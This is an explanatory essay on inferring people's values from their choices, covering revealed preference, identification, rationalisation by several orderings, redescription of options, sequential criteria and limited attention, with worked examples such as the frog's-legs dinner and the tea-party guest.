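# Identifying human values from behaviour with flexible preference models

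## What does it mean to identify values from choices?

Identifying values from behaviour means working out what a person wants or cares about from a record of what they do. Economists have worked on the problem since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding consumer theory on observed purchases. Computer scientists took it up in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes or actions) from observed sequential behaviour. In the largest published application, engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the economists' methods with the computer scientists' and finds that both face the obstacle that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

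Identifying people's values from their behaviour requires a model of how values produce behaviour. In the simplest model, a person has one stable ranking of the options and always chooses the top one. This model is rigid, and people's choices regularly violate it. A flexible model, meaning one that can fit many patterns of behaviour, might allow several rankings, lapses of attention or unknown biases. Flexible models describe people better, but they may also let very different sets of values explain the same choices. Choice theory makes this trade-off precise, and examples with three or four options are enough to show it.

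### Choice functions and orderings

A menu is any nonempty selection from a finite set of options, and a choice function is a rule that gives a person's pick from every menu, including menus the person may never see. In an example from *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023), a job applicant's choice function gives the job she would take from every set of offers she might receive. An ordering is a ranking without ties that compares every pair of options and is transitive, so that if a ranks above b and b above c, then a ranks above c. An ordering rationalises a choice function if the pick from every menu is the highest-ranked option on that menu.

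Most choice functions do not come from an ordering. With three options, only the full set and the three pairs offer a real choice. The full set allows three answers and each pair allows two, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 choice functions. But there are only 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to rank three options, so only 6 of the 24 come from an ordering. With four options, there are one menu of four, four menus of three and six pairs, which makes 4 × 3⁴ × 2⁶ = 20,736 choice functions but only 24 orderings.

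| Options | Menus with a real choice | Choice functions | Orderings | Share that an ordering rationalises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 24 | 6 | 1 in 4 |
| 4 | 11 | 20,736 | 24 | 1 in 864 |
| 5 | 26 | about 310 billion | 120 | about 1 in 2.6 billion |

These few choice functions are the ones that satisfy a single consistency condition. If a person chooses an option from a menu, they also choose it from every smaller menu that contains it. For example, someone who chooses a from {a, b, c} should not switch to b when only a and b are left. Economists call this condition property α, or independence of irrelevant alternatives.

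Choosing by an ordering satisfies the consistency condition, because an option that ranks above everything else on a large menu also ranks above everything else on any part of that menu that includes it. To prove the converse, Osborne and Rubinstein construct an ordering from the person's choices. They record the person's pick from the full set, remove it, record the pick from what remains, and continue until nothing is left. The resulting list is the candidate ordering. It remains to show that, from any menu, the person picks the option that comes earliest in the list, which we can call m. During the construction, the person picked m from a set made up of m and everything later in the list. The menu is part of that set, so by the consistency condition the person picks m from the menu too.

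The peeling also explains the numbers in the table. With four options it uses three menus, whose answers can come out in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, one for each ordering. These three answers cannot contradict one another, so they determine an ordering but do not test whether the person has one. The other eight menus do test this, because their answers can come out in 864 ways and only one is consistent with the ordering.

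An observer can also learn the ordering from pairs alone, because any two different orderings predict different choices from at least one pair. The six pairwise choices among four options therefore reveal the whole ordering and, if the model is right, the choice from every larger menu. So the restrictive model is testable, because nearly all conceivable behaviour would refute it, and identified, because the observer learns the ordering exactly if the model is true.

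The model loses both properties under a small relaxation, in which the ranking may contain ties and the person need only pick one of the best options on the menu. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, a ranking that ties all the options rationalises every choice function. No behaviour can therefore refute the relaxed model. An observer also can't learn much from the person's choices, since someone who always takes a over b may prefer a or may be indifferent between them.

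### Identification depends on the model and the data

Econometricians have a general definition that covers these cases. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity identified if the model, together with everything an observer could learn from unlimited data of a given type, determines it uniquely. Two values of the quantity are observationally equivalent if the model allows both to produce exactly the same data. If any such pair exists, the quantity is not identified. It is partially identified if the data rule out some values but leave more than one possible. In Lewbel's example, the data on a household's budget cover only food. If food takes 30% of spending, clothing takes somewhere between 0 and 70%.

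Whether values can be identified depends on both the model and the type of data. Suppose a person has a single ordering of a, b and c, and the observer sees only that they choose a from the full set. The ordering could be a, b, c or a, c, b. Repeating the same question will not show which, but asking the person to choose from {b, c} will. If they choose b, the observer knows the full ordering. Without the assumption of a single ordering, the same two answers place no constraint on the choices from {a, b} and {a, c}, so four choice functions fit.

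A reward function can predict a person's choices accurately without identifying what the person values. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that gives each action, in each situation, a reward equal to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Under the standard model of noisy choice, this reproduces the observed frequencies of any behaviour exactly, but it is generally not the true reward. Suppose a driver turns left most evenings because the left road leads home. The log-frequency reward treats turning left as something the driver enjoys for its own sake. As long as the roads stay the same, it predicts the driver's turns as accurately as the true reward would. If the city reroutes the left road so that it no longer leads home, the driver starts turning right, but the log-frequency reward still predicts left turns.

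A failure of identification also differs from sampling error, because it remains however much data of the same kind is collected, while sampling error shrinks. Yet even when a preference can be identified, a large sample may not be informative. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, consider a person who chooses between numbers from 0 to 1 and always prefers the larger. If an observer knows the person's choice between every two fractions strictly inside that range, and assumes that the preference is continuous, with no sudden jumps, the observer can conclude that the person ranks 1 at least as high as 0. But after any finite number of these choices, some continuous preference still fits them all and ranks 0 above 1. The paper therefore adds the assumption that the person prefers more to less. Then, under some technical conditions, every preference that fits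 the data approaches the true one as the number of choices grows.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Some failures of identification are harmless. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c express the same ordering as utilities of 300, 20 and 1, so no choice from a menu can distinguish them. Economists usually settle such matters by a convention called a normalisation. Lewbel stresses that whether a normalisation is harmless depends on how the numbers are used. Either set of utilities can be used to find the best option on a menu, but the two sets give different values to gambles. Under the first, a coin toss between a and c has the same expected utility as b for certain; under the second, it has more than seven times as much. An observer therefore has to say in advance which differences count as harmless.

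Ambiguity is harmful when explanations that fit the same observations call for different actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves how harmful it can be by considering two possible worlds that produce the same archive of a person's past behaviour, where the right action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. A procedure that sees only the archive must choose *a* with the same probability, q, in both worlds. It then chooses *b* with probability at most 1 − q, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time, and its worst case is no better than a coin toss. A longer archive of the same kind does not improve this bound. A direct and reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds can help.

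### From consistent choices to values

Samuelson's approach, which he called revealed preference, began as a theory of consistent choice. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, presents it as a challenge to the doctrine of ordinal utility that prevailed at the time. The economist starts with choices, checks whether they satisfy the axioms, and then works out which preferences would fit, rather than assuming preferences and deriving choices from them. Ian Little, in a passage Martins takes from the economist Amartya Sen, thought this method "scientifically more respectable". If "prefers" is only shorthand for "would choose", the method involves no claim about anyone's values.

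Claims about values also require the assumption that people's choices reflect what they want. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, the ordering that rationalises a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude to the options. Standard economics treats the two as identical. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, through a fault in their mental "operating system", always picks whatever makes them least happy. This person's choices are perfectly consistent, but the ordering that rationalises them is the reverse of what the person wants.

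A less contrived case comes from Osborne and Rubinstein. An employer interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last if nobody is. Suppose she privately scores candidates a, b, c and d at −1, −2, 1 and 3, and considers a score of 0 or more good enough. Her choices satisfy the consistency condition on every menu, and the ordering that rationalises them is c, d, b, a, but the ordering by her own scores is d, c, a, b. An observer with unlimited data would recover the first ordering exactly but would still advise her to hire c when d was available.

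This is consistent with the result that choices identify the ordering, given the model. The model separately assumes that the ordering expresses what she values, and her choices cannot test that assumption. Brain measurements cannot fully test it either. According to *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025), they can distinguish between some explanations that fit the choices equally well, but neither kind of data identifies the standard by which to judge a person's welfare. Economists had expected one ordering to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and view of what ought to happen. In 1977 Sen asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

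This gap matters when building an AI system to serve people's values. A system could predict the employer's next hire well by copying her, but when hiring on her behalf it should pick d rather than repeat her mistakes, so it must separate her values from her unknown biases. It must also act in situations that people have not faced. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour doesn't directly show what a lower tax would do. Economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then computed how they would respond to other rates. The accuracy of such a calculation depends on how well the preferences have been identified.

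### When choices break the condition

Real choices often fail the consistency test. In an online experiment that Osborne and Rubinstein report, about 1,300 people chose between camera A, with an average rating of 9.1 and 6 megapixels, and camera B, with a rating of 8.3 and 9 megapixels. Of these, 52% chose B. The next question added camera C, which was worse than B on both counts, with a rating of 8.1 and 7 megapixels. Only 2% chose C, but B's share rose to 68%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16% of them chose A from the pair and B from the larger menu, which no single ordering of the cameras allows. Perhaps C drew attention to B, or gave people a reason to choose it.

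Other violations look sensible. In Sen's best-known example, retold in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, a guest declines the last apple on the table but might take one if there were two. These choices break the condition if "an apple" counts as the same option both times, but satisfy it if "the last apple" counts as a separate option. Choices alone cannot settle which description is right. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that one cannot tell whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

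However, redescribing the options without limit can make any behaviour look consistent. If an observer may count an apple as a new option whenever the menu changes, no two menus have an option in common, so the condition never applies. Another way to accommodate the camera buyers is to leave the options alone and allow each person more than one ordering.

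## Can several orderings explain any pattern of choices?

Two orderings are enough to explain the choices of the camera buyers who broke the consistency condition. The cameras rank A, B, C by rating and B, C, A by megapixels. Someone who chose A from the pair and B from the larger menu may have gone by ratings for the pair and megapixels for the larger menu. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) turns this kind of explanation into a general model and shows how many orderings it takes.

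A rationalisation by multiple rationales is a set of orderings such that the person's choice from every menu is the best option on that menu under at least one ordering. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the menu may carry information about the options, which the person uses to decide which ordering to apply. But the definition does not limit when or why the person switches orderings.

With this much freedom, the model can explain any choice function. For N options, N orderings are enough if each puts a different option first. Whatever the person picks, the ordering that starts with that option explains it. Since such an explanation always exists, we learn nothing about the person by finding one. Kalai and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of orderings that explains all the person's choices. If one ordering is enough, the person satisfies the consistency condition. The more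 orderings are needed, the less meaningful Kalai and colleagues consider the explanation.

### How many orderings it takes

N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain any pattern of choices among N options. Let b be an option that the person does not pick from the full set. Each of the other N − 1 options gets an ordering that ranks it first and b second. If the person picks something other than b from a menu, the ordering that ranks their pick first explains the choice. If they pick b, the menu can't be the full set, so some option x is missing. The ordering that ranks x first and b second then explains the choice, because b is the best option available.

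When N is large, almost all choice functions need the full N − 1 orderings. The proof starts by supposing that N − 2 or fewer orderings explain a choice function. If two of them have the same top option, a, then a can be moved to the bottom of one of them and the orderings will still explain every choice. The unchanged ordering explains every choice of a. The altered ordering can only have explained choices of other options from menus without a, where the position of a makes no difference. Repeating this step gives every ordering a different top option.

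At least two options now come first in no ordering. Of any two such options, one (call it a) ranks above the other (b) in at most half of the orderings. Let T be the set of options that come first in the orderings where a ranks above b. The person can never pick a from a menu that contains a, b and all of T, because a member of T ranks above a in those orderings and b ranks above a in the rest.

So few orderings can therefore explain a person's choices only if the person rejects a from many menus. T has at most (N − 2)/2 members, and each option outside a, b and T can be on the menu or off it, so there are at least M = 2^((N−2)/2) such menus. A randomly drawn choice function rejects a from each of these menus with probability at most 1 − 1/N, independently of the others. There are fewer than N² × 2ᴺ ways to pick a, b and T, so the share of choice functions that N − 2 orderings can explain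 is at most N² × 2ᴺ × (1 − 1/N)ᴹ. Because M grows exponentially with N, the last factor soon shrinks much faster than the other two grow. The bound is about 1 in 600 with 20 options and below 1 in 10²²⁹ with 30.

### Five explanations of one dinner

The best-known example of switching comes from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). In the version that Kalai and colleagues use, a customer orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. The customer may reason that only a good restaurant serves frog's legs, and that only a good restaurant can be trusted to cook steak well. To complete the choice function, suppose that the customer orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and frog's legs, and steak when it has only steak and frog's legs.

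No single ordering explains these choices. One ordering has to put steak first to explain the choice from the full menu, and another has to rank chicken above steak. Checking the possibilities one by one shows that exactly five pairs of orderings explain all four choices.

| Ordering that explains steak from the full menu | Ordering that explains chicken over steak |
|---|---|
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | chicken, steak, frog's legs |
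| steak, chicken, frog's legs | chicken, frog's legs, steak |
| steak, chicken, frog's legs | frog's legs, chicken, steak |
| steak, frog's legs, chicken | chicken, steak, frog's legs |
| steak, frog's legs, chicken | chicken, frog's legs, steak |

One of the two orderings in the third row puts frog's legs at the top, although the customer never chooses them. This ordering explains only the choice between chicken and steak, when frog's legs aren't available, so no choice contradicts it.

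Knowing when the customer switches orderings would help only partly. Suppose an observer knows that the customer uses one ordering whenever frog's legs are on the menu and another whenever they are not. A single ordering must then explain the choices from all three menus with frog's legs, and only the ordering steak, chicken, frog's legs does. This eliminates the last two rows of the table. The first three remain because the customer uses the other ordering only to choose between chicken and steak, so frog's legs can go anywhere in it.

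Without such knowledge, the observer learns nothing about the customer from the fact that two orderings suffice, because two orderings can explain all 24 choice functions on three options (N − 1 is two). Six of the functions need only one ordering and the other 18 need two.

A given pair of orderings can also fit very different people. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, give the example of the orderings x, y, z and z, x, y. These explain someone who picks x from the full set but z from {x, z}, and also someone who picks z from the full set but x from {x, z}. The pair in the last row of the dinner table fits even more patterns of choice, because its orderings are the reverse of each other and so allow either choice from every pair of dishes. They fit 16 of the 24 choice functions, and exclude only those in which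 the customer orders frog's legs from the full menu.

Alcantud and colleagues propose to remove this ambiguity by specifying which ordering the person applies to each menu, so that each explanation predicts exactly one choice function. However, if the observer may match orderings to menus in any way, every choice function still has an explanation, so the model cannot be refuted.

### Does the smallest number find the real motives?

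When a model can explain any pattern of choices, it is reasonable to prefer the explanation with the fewest orderings, and with many options a low number of orderings is informative. Ten options form 1,013 menus of at least two options. A pair of orderings allows at most two different picks from each menu, and all possible pairs together can explain fewer than 1 in 10³⁷⁰ of the ways to pick one option from every menu. If two orderings explain someone's choices from all 1,013 menus, that person's behaviour is highly structured.

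Alcantud and colleagues object that the number of orderings needed to explain a choice function does little to distinguish between choice functions on large sets, because almost all of them need the maximum. This is true of choice functions drawn at random, but people do not choose at random, and a simple habit may well need only a few orderings. A more serious problem is that the number of orderings may be much larger or smaller than the number of motives.

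The number of orderings needed to explain a person's choices can be lower than the number of motives behind them. Kalai and colleagues describe a person with two aims, such as morality and self-interest, who picks the most moral option if it is moral enough and otherwise picks the option that suits them best. A single ordering explains all of this person's choices. It ranks the options above the moral threshold by how moral they are, and puts the rest below them, ranked by self-interest. If the person instead sets morality aside when the most moral option would harm their own interests too much, their choices typically violate the consistency condition and need two orderings.

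The number can also be too high, as in Sen's example of a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. Suppose there are four slices, numbered from largest to smallest. Two orderings are enough to explain the guest's choices: 2, 1, 4, 3 and 3, 4, 1, 2. When all four slices are available, the guest takes slice 2, which is best under the first ordering. When slice 1 has gone, the guest takes slice 3, which is best under the second. Seven other pairs also work, but in all eight, one ordering starts with slice 2 and the other with slice 3, so none includes a ranking by size, whether largest first or smallest first. Yet the natural explanation is that the guest wants a large slice and does not want to look greedy.

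For N slices, Kalai and colleagues prove that the guest's habit of taking the second-biggest slice needs exactly log₂ N orderings, rounded up, so a thousand slices need ten. Doubling the slices adds only one ordering. If the slices are split evenly into larger and smaller ones, and n orderings explain the guest's choices within each half, these can be joined into n orderings of all the slices, with the larger slices on top. The joined orderings explain the choice from any menu with at least two larger slices, or none. If a menu has exactly one larger slice, the guest takes the biggest of the smaller slices. One more ordering explains this choice, with the smaller slices on top and each half ranked by size.

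Fewer orderings are not enough. Each slice other than the smallest, z, has a list of the orderings that rank it above z. No list can contain every ordering, because the guest takes z from a menu of z and one bigger slice. Two slices can't have the same list either. If they did, then after some harmless rearranging, no ordering would explain why the guest takes the smaller of the two from a menu of both and z. With n orderings there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible lists, so there can be at most 2ⁿ − 1 slices besides z.

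The median procedure needs far more orderings. A voter using it places political candidates on a line from left to right and picks the middle one from every slate with an odd number of candidates. Kalai and colleagues show that explaining these choices among N candidates takes more than N − 6√N orderings and at most N − √N + 1. With 10,000 candidates, the minimum is therefore more than 9,400 and at most 9,901, while no choice function needs more than 9,999.

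Slightly fewer orderings are enough because the √N − 1 candidates furthest to the left don't need orderings that rank them first. Each of the other candidates is first in one ordering, and the far-left candidates share the second places equally. A far-left candidate can be in the middle of a slate only if the slate has very few candidates from further right. So at least one of the orderings that rank this candidate second has a first choice who is not on the slate, and that ordering explains the vote.

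The median voter follows a simple rule, but judged by the number of orderings needed to explain it, the voter's behaviour is close to the least rational possible. Kalai and colleagues suggest a better explanation, in which the voter has two directly opposed rankings and tries to balance them on every slate. A rationalisation by multiple rationales cannot express this, because it requires each choice to be the best under one of its orderings, and a compromise candidate may not be the best under either ranking.

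Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude, and point out that the explanation of the dinner is appealing partly because the rule for switching between orderings is simple, depending only on whether frog's legs are on the menu. The number of orderings does not measure how simple this rule is. In *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by pluralist ballots*, Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2023) likewise note that the model has no explicit link between menus and orderings.

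Finding the smallest number of orderings may also be impractical. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the problem is NP-complete when the observer has seen choices from only some of the menus. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

The hard part is sorting the choices into groups that one ordering can explain. An arrow runs from one menu to another if the person picked an option from the first and rejected it from the second. One ordering can explain a group of choices exactly when the arrows between their menus never form a loop. At the dinner, arrows run both ways between {chicken, steak} and {chicken, steak, frog's legs}, so the two menus need different orderings. The number of orderings needed to explain all the choices is the smallest number of loop-free groups they can be sorted into.

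Apesteguia and Ballester prove that finding the fewest orderings that explain a set of choices is hard. They show that a known hard problem, dividing a network into the fewest groups in which every member is linked to every other, can be translated into it. For each member of the network, they create a menu containing that member, everyone not linked to that member and a dummy option, and they set that member as the choice. If two members are not linked, each is on the other's menu but is not chosen there, so the two choices need different orderings. If they are linked, one ordering can explain both choices. A method that always found the fewest orderings quickly could therefore also divide any network quickly.

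If the observer has seen the choice from every menu, trying every combination of orderings takes a more manageable amount of time relative to the amount of data. But 30 options make more than a billion menus, so in practice observers will have seen choices from only some of them. The problem is hard in the worst case, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it is tractable for choices made by applying two criteria in a fixed sequence. Still, an observer with a large and irregular record of behaviour may be unable to tell whether a given explanation uses the fewest orderings.

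### Redescribing the options

If Kalai and colleagues knew why the guest avoids the largest slice, they would not count orderings. They would include the motive in the description of the options, even if a small number of orderings could explain the behaviour. A slice is then either "the largest slice, taken greedily" or "a slice taken with a larger one left on the plate". One ordering of these redescribed options is enough, however many slices there are. It ranks every slice that leaves a larger one on the plate above every slice taken greedily, and otherwise ranks larger slices above smaller ones. The guest therefore chooses the second-largest slice whenever there are at least two.

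This explanation fails if the guest takes slice 2 when all four slices are on the plate but slice 3 when only slices 1, 2 and 3 are. Greed cannot explain the change, because neither slice 2 nor slice 3 is the largest on either plate. Redescribing the options to mention one relevant feature makes the model more flexible, but the model still cannot fit every pattern of choices.

*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) gives a general account of redescription. For each option, the observer declares which menus make no relevant difference to what choosing it means. If no menu makes a difference to any option, this is the ordinary model with one ordering, but if every menu does, redescription is unlimited and any behaviour looks consistent. The following table compares these extremes with a redescription that mentions only whether frog's legs are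 on the menu.

| Explanation of choices among three dishes | Choice functions it allows, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| One ordering of the dishes | 6 |
| One ordering, with each dish described by whether frog's legs are on the menu | 10 |
| One ordering, with each dish described by the whole menu | 24 |
| Two orderings of the dishes, applied in any way | 24 |

The explanation that allows 10 choice functions fits the dinner, but it would not fit a customer who ordered steak from the full menu and then chose frog's legs when the only alternative was steak. It allows exactly the same behaviour as using one ordering for menus with frog's legs and another for menus without. Redescribing the options and adding orderings can therefore express the same hypothesis, and the behaviour it rules out depends on the limits on when the description or the ordering may change.

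An observer cannot tell from choices alone where to set these limits. Sen makes this point when he argues that judging consistency requires something external to choice, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that formal redescriptions reinforce his argument rather than answer it. An observer can describe slices as greedily or modestly taken only after learning, or guessing, that the guest cares about greed. A violation of the consistency condition therefore shows only that two claims cannot both be true, namely that the observer has described the options as the person sees them and that the person chooses consistently among the options under that description. The observer can always keep the claim of consistency by rejecting the description.

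Different cases need different kinds of external information. The guest's concern about greed makes no sense without a menu, since a slice is the largest only in comparison with others. The diner cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning frog's legs, and the menu is only evidence of that quality. In another of Sen's examples, retold by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a woman accepts a man's invitation to coffee rather than going home, but goes home when he adds that they could also smoke marijuana. The offer changes her beliefs about him, so an observer who concluded that her values had changed would be mistaken.

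It also matters whether the redescription treats a concern as a value or as a prohibition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss a proposal by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura to remove from each menu the options that social norms forbid, then look for an ordering of the rest. This works for a guest who never takes the last fruit of its kind. But someone who hasn't eaten a mango for five years might take the last mango and still leave the last pear. This person weighs politeness against other considerations, and a model that treats it as a fixed rule can't represent how much it matters to them.

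### When a new description empties the theory

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome asked how far redescribing outcomes may go. His example is a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle, which disappears if "staying at home" and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" count as different outcomes.

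The same method works for anyone. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes an investor, Herb, whose only aim is a high return, but who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" removes the cycle. If this kind of splitting is legitimate, requiring preferences to be transitive rules out no pattern of choices.

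Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only when the difference could justify preferring one to the other. Alternatively, the observer may draw finer distinctions but must require indifference wherever the difference could not justify a preference. Maurice's two ways of staying at home plausibly differ in value because one involves cowardice, but Fiat shares pay the same return whatever the alternative was, so Herb's preferences remain circular. Broome concludes that anyone who uses consistency as a test of rationality must also accept that some individual preferences are unreasonable. This is a considerable difficulty for someone trying to infer values from behaviour, because they must judge which concerns are reasonable before they can say what the person prefers.

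Filipović doubts that anyone can make this judgement without circular reasoning. Suppose that Maurice does not mind being a coward but would feel silly turning down the mountains and then watching a documentary about them at home. This feeling is a good reason to distinguish the outcomes if it changes their value, but whether it does seems to depend on whether he is right to distinguish them. If his feeling counts, it is hard to say why a strong dislike of holding Fiat in preference to Volkswagen should not count for Herb. Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is not required in every domain.

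The philosopher James Dreier proposed asking the person instead. Maurice's distinction would count as genuine if he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice this choice, because the offer of mountaineering changes what staying at home means. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test also gives the wrong answer for some people. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but she has them because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She may fail Dreier's test, although her reason seems as good as Maurice's. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the description of the options captures everything the person cares about, and offers no way to check this.

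An observer can test particular redescriptions without settling the philosophical question. If the diner orders steak because frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, a trustworthy review should also lead them to order steak when frog's legs are not on the menu. If the tea-party guest is worried about looking greedy, they should take the largest slice when nobody can see. Herb's redescription supports no such prediction because it refers only to the pairs of shares it has to explain. Redescription gives insight when it identifies a concern that also shows up in other choices, but if the observer adds a new distinction every time a choice doesn't fit, the theory no longer rules anything out.

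Even a correct redescription leaves part of the person's ranking unknown. The dinner choices show that the customer prefers steak to chicken when frog's legs are on the menu and chicken to steak when they are not. But no menu offers both chicken at a good restaurant and chicken at a doubtful one, so the observer can't tell which of those the customer prefers without a different kind of data, such as the customer's choice of restaurant.

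## Which restrictions keep a flexible choice model testable?

No behaviour can refute a model with unlimited switching between orderings, so economists have looked for models that allow inconsistent choices but specify in advance how a person chooses from a menu. Such a model can explain some violations of the consistency condition while ruling out others.

### Criteria applied in a fixed order

*Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) studies a person who applies several criteria one after another, always in the same order. A criterion need not rank every pair of options. The person discards every option that another option on the menu beats on the first criterion, applies the second criterion to the rest, and continues until one option remains. A choice function is sequentially rationalisable if some fixed list of criteria produces it in this way. With two criteria,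 the person uses the first to make a shortlist and the second to choose from it.

Their example is a commuter with three routes, A, B and C. Route C is the shortest and B the longest. B has less traffic than C, but the commuter can't compare the traffic on any other pair of routes. The commuter looks at traffic first and length second, and so takes A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it has less traffic, and C over A because it is shorter. When all three routes are open, the commuter rules out C because B has less traffic, then takes A over B because it is shorter. No single ordering of the routes explains this cycle. Such behaviour is common. In one experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of subjects chose in a cycle at least once among three options.

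Suppose instead that the commuter takes B whenever only one other route is open, but takes A when all three are. No list of criteria, however long, explains this. The first criterion that compares B with A must favour B, and so must the first that compares B with C. Neither A nor C can then eliminate B, so the commuter would take B when all three routes are open.

The model excludes some sensible people because their choices break the same rule. One is the diner who orders steak only when frog's legs are on the menu. This diner chooses chicken over either of the other dishes when offered just two, but chooses steak from the full menu. Another is the tea-party guest who takes slice 3 over slice 1 and over slice 2, but takes slice 2 when all three are on the plate.

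Suppose a camera buyer picks A from {A, B} but B from all three cameras, and would pick B over C, which is worse than B on both counts. If the buyer also picked A over C, A would win both of its pairs but lose on the full menu, which the model can't explain. The model therefore predicts that the buyer would pick C over A.

A two-step shortlist can produce a choice function if and only if the function meets two conditions. The first, Expansion, requires that an option picked from each of two menus is also picked from the two menus combined. The second, Weak WARP, is a looser version of Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person picks x over y when only those two are available, and picks x again from a larger menu containing both, they must not pick y from any part of that larger menu that includes both x and y.

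To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Manzini and Mariotti construct the two criteria from the choices. On the first criterion, x beats y if the person never picks y from a menu that contains x. On the second, x beats y if the person picks x from {x, y}. Now take any menu S from which the person picks x. The first criterion must eliminate every option z in S that beats x on the second. If it did not eliminate some such z, then for every other option in S there would be a menu containing both it and z from which the person picks z. By Expansion, the person would also pick z from all these menus combined. The combined menu contains everything in S, so it is either S itself, which contradicts the person picking x from S, or a larger menu, in which case Weak WARP forbids picking x from S.

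With three options, Expansion and Weak WARP together allow 12 of the 24 possible choice functions, compared with 6 for a single ordering. All 12 exclusions come from Expansion, because Weak WARP only has an effect when some menu lies between a pair and a larger menu, which requires at least four options.

The choices do not fully determine the criteria. In the commuter's cycle, the first criterion must put B above C, because otherwise C would eliminate A before being removed itself. The second must put C above A. But A can beat B on either criterion, so an observer who did not know the roads couldn't tell which of the two concerns led the commuter to prefer A to B.

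Manzini and Mariotti left open which choice functions longer lists of criteria can produce, and answered the question two years later in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2009). They also show that each criterion need only sort the options into good, neutral and bad, where good options beat bad ones and neutral options neither beat nor lose to any others. For a finite collection of menus, lists of such criteria can produce every choice function that lists of more refined criteria can, provided that no single criterion contains a cycle.

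### Options the person does not notice

Inconsistent choices can also come from a person with one stable ordering who overlooks some of the options. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that the person picks the best option they notice. Without a limit on attention, this assumption could explain any choices, since the person might notice only what they pick. They therefore add the condition that removing an unnoticed option leaves the set of noticed options unchanged. This holds for a buyer who considers only the three cheapest suppliers, and for a shopper who reads only the first page of search results, because page one stays the same when a product on page two sells out.

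The condition lets an observer infer preferences from some changes in choice. Suppose the person picks x from a menu, but picks something else when y is removed. If the person had not noticed y, its removal would have changed neither what they noticed nor what they picked. So they noticed y and still picked x, which means they prefer x to y. If removing y makes no difference, the observer cannot tell from this which of the two the person prefers, because the person may not have noticed y.

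In an example from Masatlioglu and colleagues, a supermarket sells products x, y, z and t, and a customer visits only its first aisle. With all four in stock, the first aisle holds y and z, and the customer picks z. When y sells out, x replaces it and the customer picks x. When z sells out too, t replaces it and the customer picks t. An observer who sees only the purchases can infer from the first change that the customer prefers z to y, and from the second that they prefer x to z, so the customer prefers x to y.

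This is correct, even though the customer never buys x when y is in stock. That happens because the shop never puts both in the first aisle. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging welfare without a model of how people choose. Under their criterion, y is better than x if the person sometimes picks y when x is available but never picks x when y is. Here, the criterion wrongly ranks y above x. The choices still do not reveal the customer's whole ranking, because no removal shows where t, the customer's favourite, ranks.

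The commuter's cycle reveals less. Removing B from the full menu changes the pick from A to C, so under limited attention the commuter prefers A to B. Removing C doesn't change the pick, so C's rank remains unknown. C could be the commuter's favourite, overlooked whenever B is open, or it could be the worst route, chosen over A only because the commuter overlooks A when B is closed.

Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that no method could learn more about the person's preferences from these choices than the inferences from removals reveal. Any ordering that agrees with those inferences reproduces the choices if the person notices only their pick and everything ranked below it. This assumption also satisfies the attention condition. An unnoticed option ranks above the pick, so removing it cannot have changed the pick, or the observer would have inferred that the pick ranks above that option.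 Every ordering that agrees with the inferences therefore explains the choices.

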